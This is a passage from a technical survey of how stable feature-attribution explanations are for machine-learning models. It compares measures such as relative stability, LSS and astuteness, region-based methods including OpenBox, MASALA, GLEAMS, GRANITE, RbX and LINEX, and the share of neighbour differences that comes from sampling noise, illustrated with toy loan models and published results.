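- Relative output stability: max of ‖(s(x) − s(x′)) / s(x)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

R(x) is the list of values in one of the network's internal layers, and h(x) is the model's raw output, before it becomes a probability. The divisions inside the bars are done feature by feature. The maximum covers neighbours with the same predicted class as x, and a small minimum value keeps each denominator above zero. Despite the names, higher values mean less stability. Only the second measure needs access to the model's internals.

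Agarwal and colleagues also prove that relative input stability is at most a constant times relative representation stability. The constant depends on how fast the internal layer can change with the input. In their experiments, this upper bound was on average 233 per cent above the measured value.

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* tested six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, with random scores as a control. The models were logistic regressions and small neural networks trained on records of German borrowers, defendants and American earners. Each of 100 test inputs per data set was compared with 50 slightly altered copies. The paper's three measures divide the change in scores by the change in the input, in the model's internal representation or in its output. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slopes over noisy copies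 of the input, did best on the representation and output measures, by 12.7 per cent on average. Because the three measures divide by different quantities, it means little that the input measure had the lowest median with every method.

Relative changes are inflated when the starting score is near zero, because they are divided by that score. For the contributions of A and B under the straight-line surrogate from the first section, relative input stability is 1 if the reference is zero and 11 if the reference is the average applicant. The ratio also depends on the starting point. In the model with the bend, the correct slopes give a ratio of 44 starting from A and 4 starting from B.

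All three measures also give a perfect 0 to an explainer that returns the same scores for every input, because the numerator is then zero. They allow the scores to change when the model changes, but do not penalise scores that stay the same.

### Comparing two surrogates halfway

Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, proposed a measure, Local Surrogate Stability (LSS), that can penalise constant scores. It treats the scores as slopes and builds a linear surrogate at each of two inputs:

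E_x(z) = f(x) + s(x) · (z − x)

Each surrogate is exact at its own input. LSS compares the two surrogates' predictions at the midpoint m between x and x′, divides the gap by the distance, and takes the worst neighbour:

LSS(x) = max over x′ within ε of x of |E_x(m) − E_x′(m)| / ‖x − x′‖

They tested it on a standard image network, using 50 photographs and 50 altered copies of each. One of their explainers, Fake-CAM, deliberately returns the same map for every image. It had a perfect Lipschitz estimate of 0 but the worst LSS, 3.70. The plain slopes had the best LSS, which rounded to 0.00. *There is More to Attention* (2025) later used LSS alongside the Lipschitz estimate on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, because the Lipschitz estimate gives a bad score to a correct explanation of an unstable model.

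A second sham, which marks the centre of every image as important, did better. Its LSS of 0.61 was close to the 0.59 of a genuine method called FEM. The size of the scores contributes to this result. LSS treats every score as a slope, but many methods, including FEM, produce maps of relative importance instead. Small scores add little error to the surrogate even if they are wrong.

Writing out the gap at the midpoint shows what LSS measures:

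|E_x(m) − E_x′(m)| = |f(x) − f(x′) − ½(s(x) + s(x′)) · (x − x′)|

Only the average of the two sets of slopes appears. For A and B in the model with the bend, the correct income slopes average 0.5, which accounts exactly for the difference of 0.05 in the predictions. The constant slope of 0.5 also accounts for it exactly, as would the correct slopes swapped between the two applicants. The table compares the measures for correct and constant income slopes, starting from A and treating the prediction as the raw output. Lower is better in every row.

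| Measure | Correct slopes | 0.5 for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz ratio, A and B | 8 | 0 |
| Relative input stability, A and B | 44 | 0 |
| Relative output stability, A and B | 160 | 0 |
| LSS gap, A and B | 0 | 0 |
| LSS, worst neighbour within 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Testing against the worst neighbour shows that the constant slope is wrong, because the model's outputs for two applicants who both earn more than 0.5 differ by 0.1 per unit of income, not 0.5. But the same test also penalises the correct slopes, because for a neighbour just below the bend, the average of the two points' slopes is again 0.5, although almost all of the distance from A lies above the bend, where the slope is 0.1.

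LSS works much better on a smooth model. Suppose that near an income of 0.5 the prediction is 0.6 − 4·(income − 0.5)², so middle incomes get the highest predictions. The correct slopes have an LSS of exactly 0, while a constant slope of 0 has an LSS of 0.8 at A.

The formula also shows that LSS is close to a test of fidelity, since the gap is small if each surrogate predicts the black box well at the other input. The experiment supports this, because LSS ranked the seven genuine methods in the same order as a measure of how well the surrogate predicts nearby outputs (a rank correlation of 1.00). The rank correlation between LSS and the Lipschitz estimate was 0.82. Xu-Darme and colleagues also compared the average results for random neighbours with those for neighbours chosen to destabilise the network. The correlation was 0.832 for LSS and 0.678 for the Lipschitz estimate, though seven methods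 are few for such a comparison.

### Limits set by the model's smoothness

A different approach is to derive from the model how much the scores can change. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, define an explainer's astuteness as the probability that two nearby inputs get similar scores:

A(r, λ) = P( ‖s(x) − s(x′)‖ ≤ λ·‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r )

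Here x and x′ are random draws from the data. An astuteness of 1 means the scores of nearby inputs practically never differ by more than λ times the distance between the inputs. Because astuteness is a probability over all nearby pairs, a few jumps affect it much less than they affect L̂.

Their theorem for SHAP assumes a model whose prediction changes by at most L per unit of distance. When the input moves a distance t, the predictions with a feature present and with it absent each change by at most L·t. Their difference therefore changes by at most 2L·t, and so does the Shapley value, which averages such differences. Measured by straight-line distance, the full set of d scores changes by at most 2√d·L per unit of distance. If L holds only for most pairs of inputs, the limit on the scores holds with a certain probability, under extra assumptions about inputs with missing features. Khan and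 colleagues prove a similar result for occlusion.

The limit is loose. With ten features and L = 1, it is 6.3 per unit, so the SHAP scores of two applicants 0.10 apart could differ by 0.63 while their predictions differ by at most 0.10. Measured astuteness was above the predicted minimum in every experiment, often by a wide margin. In a more direct test, Khan and colleagues trained the same network with no limit, a mild limit and a strict limit on its steepness. Astuteness reached 1 at a smaller λ when the limit on steepness was stricter, which supports the claim that smoother models have more stable scores.

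However, Khan and colleagues used large neighbourhoods when they estimated how smooth the models were. They set the neighbourhood radius r to the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs counted as nearby. An explainer that gives every input the same scores also has an astuteness of 1. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that robustness can conflict with correctness, and that LIME with bins is not astute however smooth the model is.

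### A guarantee for a version of LIME

In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove a limit for C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features. C-LIME draws samples from a normal distribution centred on the input, with standard deviation σ for every feature, and fits an ordinary linear regression, whose slopes are the scores. It uses no bins, weights or penalty.

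With unlimited samples, these slopes equal the average gradient of the black box over the same normal distribution, where the gradient is the list of the model's exact slopes at a point. SmoothGrad computes the same average directly. Two neighbours therefore have similar scores if their clouds of samples overlap heavily, and wider clouds overlap more. If G is the length of the model's largest gradient, the theorem states that

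‖s(x) − s(x′)‖ ≤ (G / 2σ) · ‖x − x′‖

For G = 1, the constant is 1 when σ = 0.5 and 5 when σ = 0.1. The scores of two applicants 0.10 apart could then differ by at most 0.1 with the wide samples and at most 0.5 with the narrow ones.

The proof contains an error that makes this limit too strict by up to a factor of two. It should bound the whole area between the two bell curves, but it uses a standard bound on half of that area. The corrected limit is G/σ, or 2 and 10 in the example. The printed constant fails for the wave-shaped model f(x) = sin(2πx)/2π. Its slope is cos(2πx), so G = 1. With σ = 0.1, the C-LIME score is 0.82·cos(2πx), which changes by up to 5.2 per unit, more than the 5 that the theorem allows.

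The same wave shows the cost of wider sampling.

| σ | Constant as printed | Corrected constant | C-LIME score where the true slope is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 0.82 |

At σ = 0.5, each cloud of samples covers more than a full wave, so the rises and falls cancel. The scores are close to zero everywhere and therefore very stable, but a reader would conclude that the feature hardly matters. Tuning LIME's kernel width involves the same compromise.

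The theorem also uses the size of the gradient, although correct slopes differ only when the gradient changes. If the model is a straight line with slope 10, its correct slopes never change, but the corrected constant at σ = 0.5 is 20. The theorem therefore gives an upper bound that can be far above the actual change in the correct slopes.

Agarwal and colleagues tested C-LIME on small networks trained on artificial data, company bankruptcies and online shopping visits. They explained each test input and ten close neighbours with σ = 1 and recorded the largest difference in scores. The average of these differences approached zero as the number of samples grew. For the bankruptcy data, smaller values of σ gave stable scores with fewer samples, the reverse of what the ceiling suggests. Sampling noise can explain this, because a smooth model is nearly straight over a narrow sampling region,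 so the fitted slopes vary less from run to run.

### How much did the model change?

To apply this view, an analyst needs to measure how much the model's behaviour differs between two inputs, and the change in output can mislead. It fails for the model in which middle incomes do best. Applicants with incomes of 0.45 and 0.55 both have a prediction of 0.59, but the correct slopes are +0.4 and −0.4. Relative output stability divides this change in slope by a number close to zero, so the result indicates extreme instability. A steep linear model produces the opposite error. Its output changes a lot between nearby inputs while its slopes stay the same, so dividing by the change in output hides noise in the scores.

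Internal representations could in principle reveal that a network computes the same output in a different way. But for neural networks, the experiments on relative stability used the first layer's values before the rectified linear units were applied. Those values are only weighted sums of the inputs, so they cannot show the bends in the network's behaviour that the units later create.

The change in the scores is just as hard to reduce to one number. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines how scores change when an analyst divides numerical features into bins. The size of KernelSHAP's scores changed by up to 59 times the sampling noise, but the median rank correlation never fell below 0.979 and the top three features stayed the same. A user who relies on the size of the scores would see a large change that someone who only wants a shortlist of features would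 not notice. The experiment changed the representation rather than the input, but comparing neighbouring inputs also requires choosing whether to measure changes in size or in rank.

Measured stability also depends on how the neighbours are chosen. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, measure stability by the average rank correlation between an input's scores and those of its neighbours. They argue that adding random noise to an input may produce neighbours unlike any real data, and that the measured stability will then be lower than with realistic neighbours. They therefore generate neighbours by moving each input slightly towards a typical example from the data.

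These choices can reverse a comparison between methods. Khan and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on four data sets with two models each. In three of the eight cases, the method with better astuteness had worse relative input stability. On the Adult income data with logistic regression, for example, SHAP had the higher astuteness (0.114 against 0.042, averaged over a range of λ), but LIME had the better relative input stability (1.72 against 1.86). The stability values came from a public leaderboard, so part of the disagreement may come from differences in the neighbours used.

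## The case for giving one set of scores to a whole region

Judging scores by how much the model changes requires a comparison for every pair of neighbours. Under the third view of instability, the analyst instead starts by dividing the inputs into regions where the black box behaves similarly, then fits one surrogate to each region. If the black box treats every input in a region the same way, those inputs should have the same explanation, and fitting a separate surrogate to each one only adds noise.

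If regions R₁ to R_K cover the input space without overlapping, the surrogate is

g(x) = aₖ + wₖ · x, for x in Rₖ

where wₖ is the list of slopes for region k. Two inputs in the same region have identical slopes by construction. Whether the slopes are right depends on whether the black box is close to linear, with those slopes, throughout the region. Contributions still vary within a region, because they also depend on the input's distance from the reference.

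The bank model bends at an income of 0.5, so it needs two regions, with an income slope of 0.9 below the bend and 0.1 above it. Giving every applicant a slope of 0.5 is wrong because it treats the two regions as one.

Britton (2019), in *VINE*, calls such explanations regional and gives a practical reason for them. In a model of bicycle hire, knowing that today's temperature added 60 rides does not tell a reader how temperature affects any other day, whereas a regional explanation specifies the days it covers, for example that temperature raises ridership at weekends but matters less on weekdays. An early regional method, k-LIME, sorts the inputs into k clusters, fits a linear model to each, and uses a single global surrogate for inputs that belong to no cluster (*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, 2020).

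### Exact regions in a neural network

For a neural network built from rectified linear units, the division can be exact. Each hidden unit is either on, and passes its input forward unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, use this fact in a method called OpenBox. Once we know which units are on, every layer is a linear formula, and so is the whole network. With one hidden layer,

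z = W₂·D·(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)·x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂)

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the network's weights and constants, and z is its output before conversion to a probability. D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The slopes are the entries of W₂DW₁, which depends on x only through D, so all inputs that switch on the same units have the same slopes.

These inputs form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. A unit in the first layer is on when a linear function of x is positive, so the border between its on and off states is flat. As long as the earlier units keep their states, the input to a later unit is also linear in x, so that unit's border within the region is flat too.

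Three hidden units are enough to build the bank model with the bend:

f(x) = 0.9·max(0, x₁) − 0.8·max(0, x₁ − 0.5) − 0.3·max(0, x₂)

Three units have eight possible on/off patterns, but the first and last units are always on when income and debt are positive. So only two patterns occur, and the border between them is at an income of 0.5.

OpenBox goes through the training inputs, records each one's pattern, and computes the slopes for each new pattern. It can also list the inequalities that define a polytope, so the user can see why an input belongs there. It needs the network's weights, so it does not work on a black box that users can only query.

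Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on small networks. One network, with ten hidden units, distinguished ankle boots from bags in 28-by-28 images and used 78 of 1,024 possible patterns. Another network of the same size distinguished coats from pullovers and used 23. On 600 test images per task, OpenBox's predictions matched the network's exactly, while LIME's sometimes fell outside the range from 0 to 1. The researchers then compared each image's slopes with those of its nearest neighbour, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of slopes point in the same direction. OpenBox scored 1 for about half of the images. LIME scored lower overall, but the paper sorts the two sets of results separately, so it does not compare them image by image.

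The other half of the images had a nearest neighbour in a different polytope, even in networks this small. The number of polytopes can grow quickly with the number of units. With two features, a single layer of N units can cut the plane into as many as 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 pieces, which is 500,501 for 1,000 units. More features allow more pieces. In the worst case that Chu and colleagues consider, every training input has its own pattern. OpenBox then returns the exact slopes at each input, but no two training inputs share an explanation.

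Training the network differently can reduce the number of polytopes. When Chu and colleagues forced the weights to be non-negative and mostly zero, the boots-and-bags network used 3 patterns instead of 78, with the same test accuracy of 0.999. The coats-and-pullovers network only went from 23 to 18. This method changes the model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

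Exact regions have two more drawbacks. In a classifier, the shared slopes are those of the raw outputs z, not of the probability. With two classes, the slope of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the difference between the two raw outputs, so within the same polytope it is about 25 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99. For a random forest or a boosted ensemble of ordinary decision trees, exact regions give no useful scores, because the prediction is constant within each region and every slope is zero.

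### Clustering inputs by linear trend

An approximate partition allows larger regions but introduces some error. In *MASALA*, Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) look for ranges of each feature over which the predictions follow a straight line. Their method needs only the training inputs and the black box's predictions for them.

1. MASALA takes one feature at a time. Around each training point it fits a small weighted regression of the predictions on that feature, which gives the local trend.
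2. It computes the dissimilarity of every pair of points as the sum of three differences: in local trend, in feature value, and in the number of points nearby. Each difference is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
3. It clusters the points by dissimilarity, fits a line to each cluster, and adjusts the clusters until the total error of the lines stops falling.
4. It tidies the clusters. If one lies inside another, the larger absorbs it. If two overlap, MASALA divides them at the midpoint of the overlap. It merges a cluster that has too few points or covers too narrow a range with a neighbour, then repeats the clustering until the number of clusters settles.
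5. To explain an input, it finds the input's cluster on every feature and collects the training points that share all of them. It fits one linear regression to the predictions for these points, and the coefficients are the scores.

The regions are therefore boxes. Their number is the number of clusters on each feature, multiplied together, so three clusters on each of ten features give 59,049 boxes, more than the number of records in either data set that Anwar and colleagues used. The tidying step checks that each feature's clusters contain enough points but does not check the boxes, so some boxes may have too few points for a reliable regression.

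Anwar and colleagues compared MASALA with LIME and with CHILLI, their earlier modification of LIME, which draws samples that resemble the training data near the input. They used two black boxes, a boosted tree ensemble that predicts how much longer an aircraft engine will last (the PHM08 data) and a recurrent neural network that predicts air temperature at Heathrow Airport (MIDAS). Consistency is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the normalised scores over ten repeats. Error is the average gap between the surrogate's prediction and the black box's at the explained input. The table shows results for the narrowest and widest kernels they tried.

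| Method and kernel width | Consistency, PHM08 | Consistency, MIDAS | Error, PHM08 | Error, MIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 70.84 | 0.00 |
| LIME, 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 66.95 | 4.66 |
| CHILLI, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 67.21 | 0.00 |
| CHILLI, 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 60.53 | 1.09 |
| MASALA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 35.94 | 0.50 |

MASALA's consistency is 1.00 by design, because it computes the clusters once and reuses them. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a different clustering might fit equally well but give different scores, and that it would then be unclear which scores are correct.

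On PHM08, MASALA's error is much lower than the other methods' but still large. The ensemble's predictions of engine life have a root-mean-square error of 59.5, so a surrogate that differs from the ensemble by 36 on average approximates it only roughly. LIME's error was exactly 70.84 at three of the four kernel widths, which suggests that the width had little effect on its fit and that LIME may not have been working properly on these data.

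With narrow kernels, LIME and CHILLI reach almost zero error on MIDAS, while MASALA does not. But the test covers only 20 randomly chosen inputs, and it measures error at those inputs, not at their neighbours. A narrow-kernel surrogate is centred on the input, so it can predict well there even if it fails a short distance away. MASALA lacks this advantage because it uses one regression for a whole box. The comparison therefore favours the narrow kernels, and it does not show whether any of the surrogates is accurate across the region it is supposed to cover.

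### One surrogate for each cell

MASALA fixes its regions before it fits the final surrogates, whereas *GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) divides regions based on how well the surrogates fit. GLEAMS spreads points evenly over the whole input space, queries the black box at each, and fits a linear regression to all of them. If R² is below 0.95, it splits the space in two along one feature and fits a regression to each region. It continues until every region reaches 0.95 or has too few points to divide.

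To choose where to cut a cell, GLEAMS sorts the cell's points by one feature and keeps running totals of the regression's errors, both unweighted and multiplied by each feature's value. If the black box is linear in the cell, the totals stay near zero. GLEAMS repeats the process for every feature and cuts where the combined size of the totals is largest.

Once the cells are in place, an explanation requires no further queries, and the user can see the exact boundaries of the cell it covers. The user can also explore what-if questions with GLEAMS by changing one feature of an input and checking the surrogate for each cell the input enters.

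The model can change within a cell even when the cell's R² is high. Suppose that incomes and debts are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the bank model with the bend. A single regression has an R² of 0.89, so GLEAMS cuts the region. The running totals are largest at an income of 0.75, where the model's predictions cross back below the fitted line, so GLEAMS cuts there instead of at the bend. The cell below 0.75 has an R² of 0.96, so GLEAMS stops, even though the bend is inside that cell.

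| Applicant | Income | Correct income slope | GLEAMS income slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.69 |

A and B share a cell and have perfectly stable slopes, but A's slope is almost seven times too large. A stricter threshold would force more cuts. Visani and colleagues report that GLEAMS recovered the artificial models with rectangular pieces in their own tests, with an average R² of 1 for models that jumped between pieces and 0.98 for continuous ones.

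GLEAMS had mixed results on real data. One measure was the rank correlation between the size of each feature's score and how much the prediction changes when that feature varies within the GLEAMS cell. For a neural network trained on wine data, the correlation was 0.77 for GLEAMS, 0.51 for LIME and 0.53 for SHAP. For a network trained on house sales, it was −0.19 for GLEAMS, 0.63 for LIME and 0.82 for SHAP. Visani and colleagues attribute the house-sales result to the larger number of features, which makes the model's surface more complex, and expect that more query points would help. They also trained models on a known subset of the features and counted how many of these each method ranked at the top. GLEAMS found between 50 and 77 per cent, fewer than LIME in every case. Visani and colleagues did not measure neighbour stability. GLEAMS also assumes that every feature is continuous.

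### Regions where explanation methods agree

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) instead choose regions by whether two explanation methods give the same scores there. They trace disagreement to differences in how the methods divide credit when features interact and in whether the methods account for correlations between features.

One example of an interaction is the term 3·x₁·x₂, where x₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. A method that averages over x₂ gives x₁ a score of zero, because the positive and negative effects cancel. A method that keeps x₂ at its actual value gives x₁ a score of 3x₁ when x₂ is 1 and −3x₁ when x₂ is −1. If we split the data into two regions by the sign of x₂, both methods give these same scores in each region. MASALA could miss this split because neither feature shows a trend on its own.

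GRANITE builds a decision tree that minimises the remaining disagreement. For a region Ω and two methods with scores φ and ψ, it computes

disagreement(Ω) = average over x in Ω of Σᵢ (φᵢ(x) − ψᵢ(x))²

or the same sum with absolute values. A penalty for each extra region keeps the tree small.

Agreement between methods would mean little if both could be wrong in the same way. But Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two methods treat absent features alike, any difference between them is a weighted sum of interaction terms. Splitting on disagreement therefore looks for regions in which the model has the additive form

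f(x) = c + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_d(x_d)

In such a region, a feature's score depends only on that feature's own value. Two applicants with the same income get the same income score whatever their debts. The slope for income may still vary with income, because each hᵢ can be a curve. GRANITE thus removes one reason for neighbours' scores to differ, namely interactions between features.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on models of hourly bicycle hire. It split the data by working day and hour, because hire peaks at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. For a boosted tree ensemble, the disagreement caused by interactions fell to 30 per cent of its original value after one level of splits, 12 per cent after two and 4 per cent after three, which gives at most eight regions. The disagreement caused by correlations fell to 11 per cent after three levels. The regions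 were learned on training data and the disagreement was measured on test data. However, these results cover only one data set and do not show how stable the scores are between neighbours.

GRANITE works best where effects change abruptly. One split removes all the disagreement over 3·x₁·x₂ when x₂ is binary. If both features vary evenly from 0 to 1, dividing x₂ into K equal parts leaves 1/K² of the squared disagreement, so reducing it to 4 per cent takes five regions for a single interaction. R-LOCO also groups inputs with similar feature importance and scores each group together, and it too depends on well-placed regions.

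### Scores jump at the borders

The main objection to all these partitions is that two almost identical inputs get different scores if a border runs between them, as they do at the edges of LIME's bins.

Smaller regions do not solve the problem. For example, the model that favours middle incomes predicts 0.6 − 4·(income − 0.5)², so its true slope falls steadily from 4 to −4 as income rises from 0 to 1. If we divide incomes into equal cells, the least-squares slope in each cell equals the true slope at the cell's midpoint.

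| Cells for income | Jump in slope at each border | Largest error in slope | Cells if ten features are divided this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 10,000,000,000 |

Using more cells makes the jumps in scores between cells smaller but more frequent, and there is soon too little data to fill them all. Nearby inputs are also more likely to fall into different cells when there are many features. With four cells per feature, two inputs differing by 0.01 on each of ten features have about a one in four chance of landing in different cells.

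One reply is that some jumps are correct. In the bank model with the bend, the income slope changes from 0.9 to 0.1 at an income of 0.5, and a hire model may treat Saturday differently from Friday. Under the second view, the scores should jump in such cases. This defence works only if the border lies where the model changes, which OpenBox guarantees. GLEAMS put its border at 0.75 in the bank example instead of 0.5, and MASALA's midpoint rule for overlapping clusters does not depend on where the model changes. A badly placed border can also make the surrogate's predictions jump. In the GLEAMS example, the surrogate's prediction drops by 0.09 as income passes 0.75, although the model's prediction keeps rising.

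Unlike LIME with a smooth kernel, a partition also shows when an input is close to a border where the scores change. GLEAMS shows the edges of the cell, and OpenBox can list the inequalities that define the polytope. An applicant close to a border could be shown both sets of scores and told which feature separates them.

The analyst could blend the surrogates near a border, so that the scores change gradually from one set to the other. For the model that favours middle incomes, interpolating between the slopes at neighbouring midpoints recovers the true slope exactly. For the model with the bend, blending makes correct scores wrong. If the blend runs from an income of 0.4 to 0.6, B's income slope becomes 0.7 instead of 0.9, and A's becomes 0.3 instead of 0.1. Blending is therefore safe only if the analyst already knows that the model changes gradually. ExplainReduce and certified trust regions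 both give up the strict partition. ExplainReduce selects a few existing surrogates to serve many inputs, while certified trust regions surround individual inputs.

### Giving each input its own region

*RbX* (Lemhadri, Li and Hastie, 2022) also gives each input its own region, but defines the region by the model's predictions. The user specifies which predictions count as close to the input's prediction, and RbX approximates the set of inputs with such predictions by a polytope. A feature's score is the distance the input must move along that feature to leave the polytope, so a smaller score means a more important feature.

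In the model that favours middle incomes, applicants A and B, with incomes of 0.55 and 0.45, have the same prediction but opposite slopes. If predictions within 0.05 count as close, both applicants have the same region, with incomes from 0.38 to 0.62. The smallest change that takes A out of the region is earning 0.07 more, and for B it is earning 0.07 less. RbX correctly gives the two applicants scores of opposite sign, whereas a shared surrogate for the region would give income a slope of zero.

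*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2023) keeps a separate linear surrogate for each input but tries to make its scores valid for neighbouring inputs too. The paper points out that it makes little sense to advise one loan applicant to raise their salary and a very similar applicant to lower theirs. Its method, LINEX, creates several neighbourhoods around the input and retains a feature's effect only to the extent that it is consistent across them.

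It does this through a game in which each neighbourhood is a player with its own list of coefficients, and the surrogate is the sum of the lists. The neighbourhoods take turns adjusting their lists so that the sum fits their own samples best, but no coefficient may go beyond ±γ. Suppose γ is 1 and two neighbourhoods, fitted separately, would give income slopes of 0.9 and 0.1. The first neighbourhood's coefficient rises to the limit of 1, and the second's falls to −0.9. The sum is then 0.1, which fits the second neighbourhood best, and neither can improve its fit. If the separate slopes are 0.4 and −0.4, the two coefficients end at 1 and −1, and the sum is zero.

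Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that, for two neighbourhoods with independent features, LINEX returns the smaller slope when the two slopes have the same sign and zero when their signs differ. The proof requires that γ is large enough and that the penalty on the total size of the coefficients does not interfere.

The experiments measured the average difference between the scores of neighbouring inputs, the agreement of their signs (from 0 to 1), and the surrogate's error at its own input. The methods compared with LINEX in the table include MeLIME, a version of LIME that generates realistic neighbours. Each pair of numbers gives the other method's result, then LINEX's.

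| Data | Rival | Score difference | Sign agreement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | LIME | 0.319, 0.044 | 0.646, 0.802 | 0.015, 0.013 |
| Medical spending | MAPLE | 0.007, 0.007 | 0.957, 0.950 | 0.063, 0.098 |
| Clothing images | MeLIME | 0.007, 0.002 | 0.769, 0.780 | 0.001, 0.100 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | MeLIME | 0.014, 0.006 | 0.546, 0.679 | 0.100, 0.090 |

Across all the measures, LINEX was better than the rivals in 21 of 40 cases and worse in 5. On the medical data with MAPLE's neighbourhoods, it was no more stable and fitted less well, and on the clothing images it was more stable but had a much larger error. The score difference also favours LINEX somewhat, because LINEX tends to produce small scores, and smaller scores differ by less. Sign agreement does not have this flaw, since a score of zero lowers it. In a trial at a financial institution, experts found that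 LINEX's scores, especially their signs, made sense for 913 of 1,000 invoices that a fraud model had assessed. The experts could not see how the model used the features, so they could judge only whether the scores were plausible.

The evidence that LINEX detects changes in the model is weaker. In the experiments, both neighbourhoods were random resamples of one set of points around the input. With enough points, two resamples give nearly the same slopes even if the model bends in the middle of the neighbourhood, so there is little disagreement for the game to resolve. The Iris results also suggest that much of the gain comes from reducing noise. Averaging LIME's scores over the two resamples cut the difference between neighbours from 0.319 to 0.143, nearly two thirds of LINEX's improvement.

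Neighbourhoods that covered different parts of the region would make better use of the method, but the scores could then leave out useful information. In the model that favours middle incomes, neighbourhoods on either side of the peak would give slopes of 0.4 and −0.4, so LINEX would give income a score of zero for applicants with incomes of 0.45 and 0.55. The two applicants would no longer get contradictory advice, but neither would learn that an income closer to 0.5 would improve their prediction.

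## How much of the difference between neighbours is sampling noise

The Iris results for LINEX suggested that much of the difference between neighbours was sampling noise. To measure this noise in general, an analyst can explain each input several times and compare how much the scores vary between runs on the same input with how much they vary between neighbouring inputs. If the two amounts are equal, noise can account for the whole difference between neighbours, but if the scores vary more between neighbours, something else must contribute.

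### The comparison test

Suppose that a feature's score has the long-run average β_A at input A and β_B at input B, and that the sampling errors have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B. On average,

(run on A − another run on A)² = 2σ_A²

(run on A − run on B)² = (β_A − β_B)² + σ_A² + σ_B²

The analyst averages the repeat-run figures for A and B, which gives σ_A² + σ_B², and subtracts this from the neighbour figure. The remainder is (β_A − β_B)², the part of the difference that more samples would not remove.

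In the age example, the applicants aged 31 and 39 have the same expected score, so any difference between their scores is noise. For those aged 39 and 41, noise makes up only about 0.5 per cent of the squared difference with 5,000 samples per run, but it would make up about 35 per cent with 50. Noise's share therefore depends on LIME's settings as well as on the inputs.

The other 99.5 per cent comes from the edge of LIME's bin at 40, not from a change in the model. The test therefore isolates sampling noise but can't distinguish a change in the model from a flaw in the explainer.

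The runs also need independent random draws. If the analyst uses the same seed for A and B, their errors partly cancel, and the subtraction removes more noise than the neighbour figure contains.

### A study that measures both

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos report both quantities for the same models. They replace LIME's linear surrogate with a neural decision tree. To build it, they fit an ordinary decision tree to the samples, convert it into a small neural network with smooth transitions in place of hard thresholds, and train this network to match the black box. The black box is a larger neural network with four hidden layers, trained separately on each of eight data sets.

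They measure both quantities by average cosine similarity. "Stability" compares the scores from repeated runs, and "regularity" compares an input's scores with those of its two nearest neighbours in the data. If we scale two lists of scores to length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 × (1 − cosine similarity). The share of the neighbour difference that is noise is therefore roughly

noise share = (1 − stability) / (1 − regularity)

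The table applies this formula to the published averages.

| Data | Linear: stability | Linear: regularity | Linear: noise share | Neural tree: stability | Neural tree: regularity | Neural tree: noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.997 | 0.812 | 2% | 0.991 | 0.915 | 11% |
| Iris flowers | 0.994 | 0.743 | 2% | 0.943 | 0.820 | 32% |
| Wine | 0.999 | 0.830 | 1% | 0.998 | 0.910 | 2% |
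| Handwritten digits | 0.980 | 0.654 | 6% | 0.816 | 0.563 | 42% |
| Forest cover | 0.984 | 0.890 | 15% | 0.931 | 0.849 | 46% |
| California housing | 0.999 | 0.834 | 1% | 0.973 | 0.794 | 13% |
| Diabetes | 0.999 | 0.956 | 2% | 0.998 | 0.978 | 9% |
| Ames housing | 0.998 | 0.976 | 8% | 0.990 | 0.893 | 9% |

With the linear surrogate, noise accounts for at most 15 per cent of the difference between neighbours. The neural tree is more flexible, so its scores depend more on the particular samples, and the noise share rises to 46 per cent. The paper also reports both measures for a plain decision tree and ten other LIME variants, including S-LIME and GLIME. The noise share stays below half for every method on every data set.

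DLIME is the clearest case in which removing sampling noise did not make neighbours' scores more alike. Its stability is exactly 1, but its regularity is only 0.508 to 0.844, lower than that of ordinary linear LIME on all eight data sets.

When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos increased the number of neighbours in the average from one to ten, regularity fell for all three surrogates, most slowly for the linear one. This also suggests that noise is not the only cause of the difference between neighbours. Noise should be about the same for near and far neighbours, so if it were the only cause, including farther neighbours would hardly change regularity.

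The rest of the difference does not necessarily come from the black box. On the diabetes data, the gap between stability and regularity is 0.205 for the plain decision tree and 0.020 for the neural tree. Both trees explain the same network, so the surrogates must cause the contrast.

For California housing, the neural tree's regularity is 0.040 below the linear surrogate's and its stability is 0.026 below, so about two thirds of the regularity shortfall is noise. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos instead attribute the lower regularity to the tree's more faithful fit to the network's curves.

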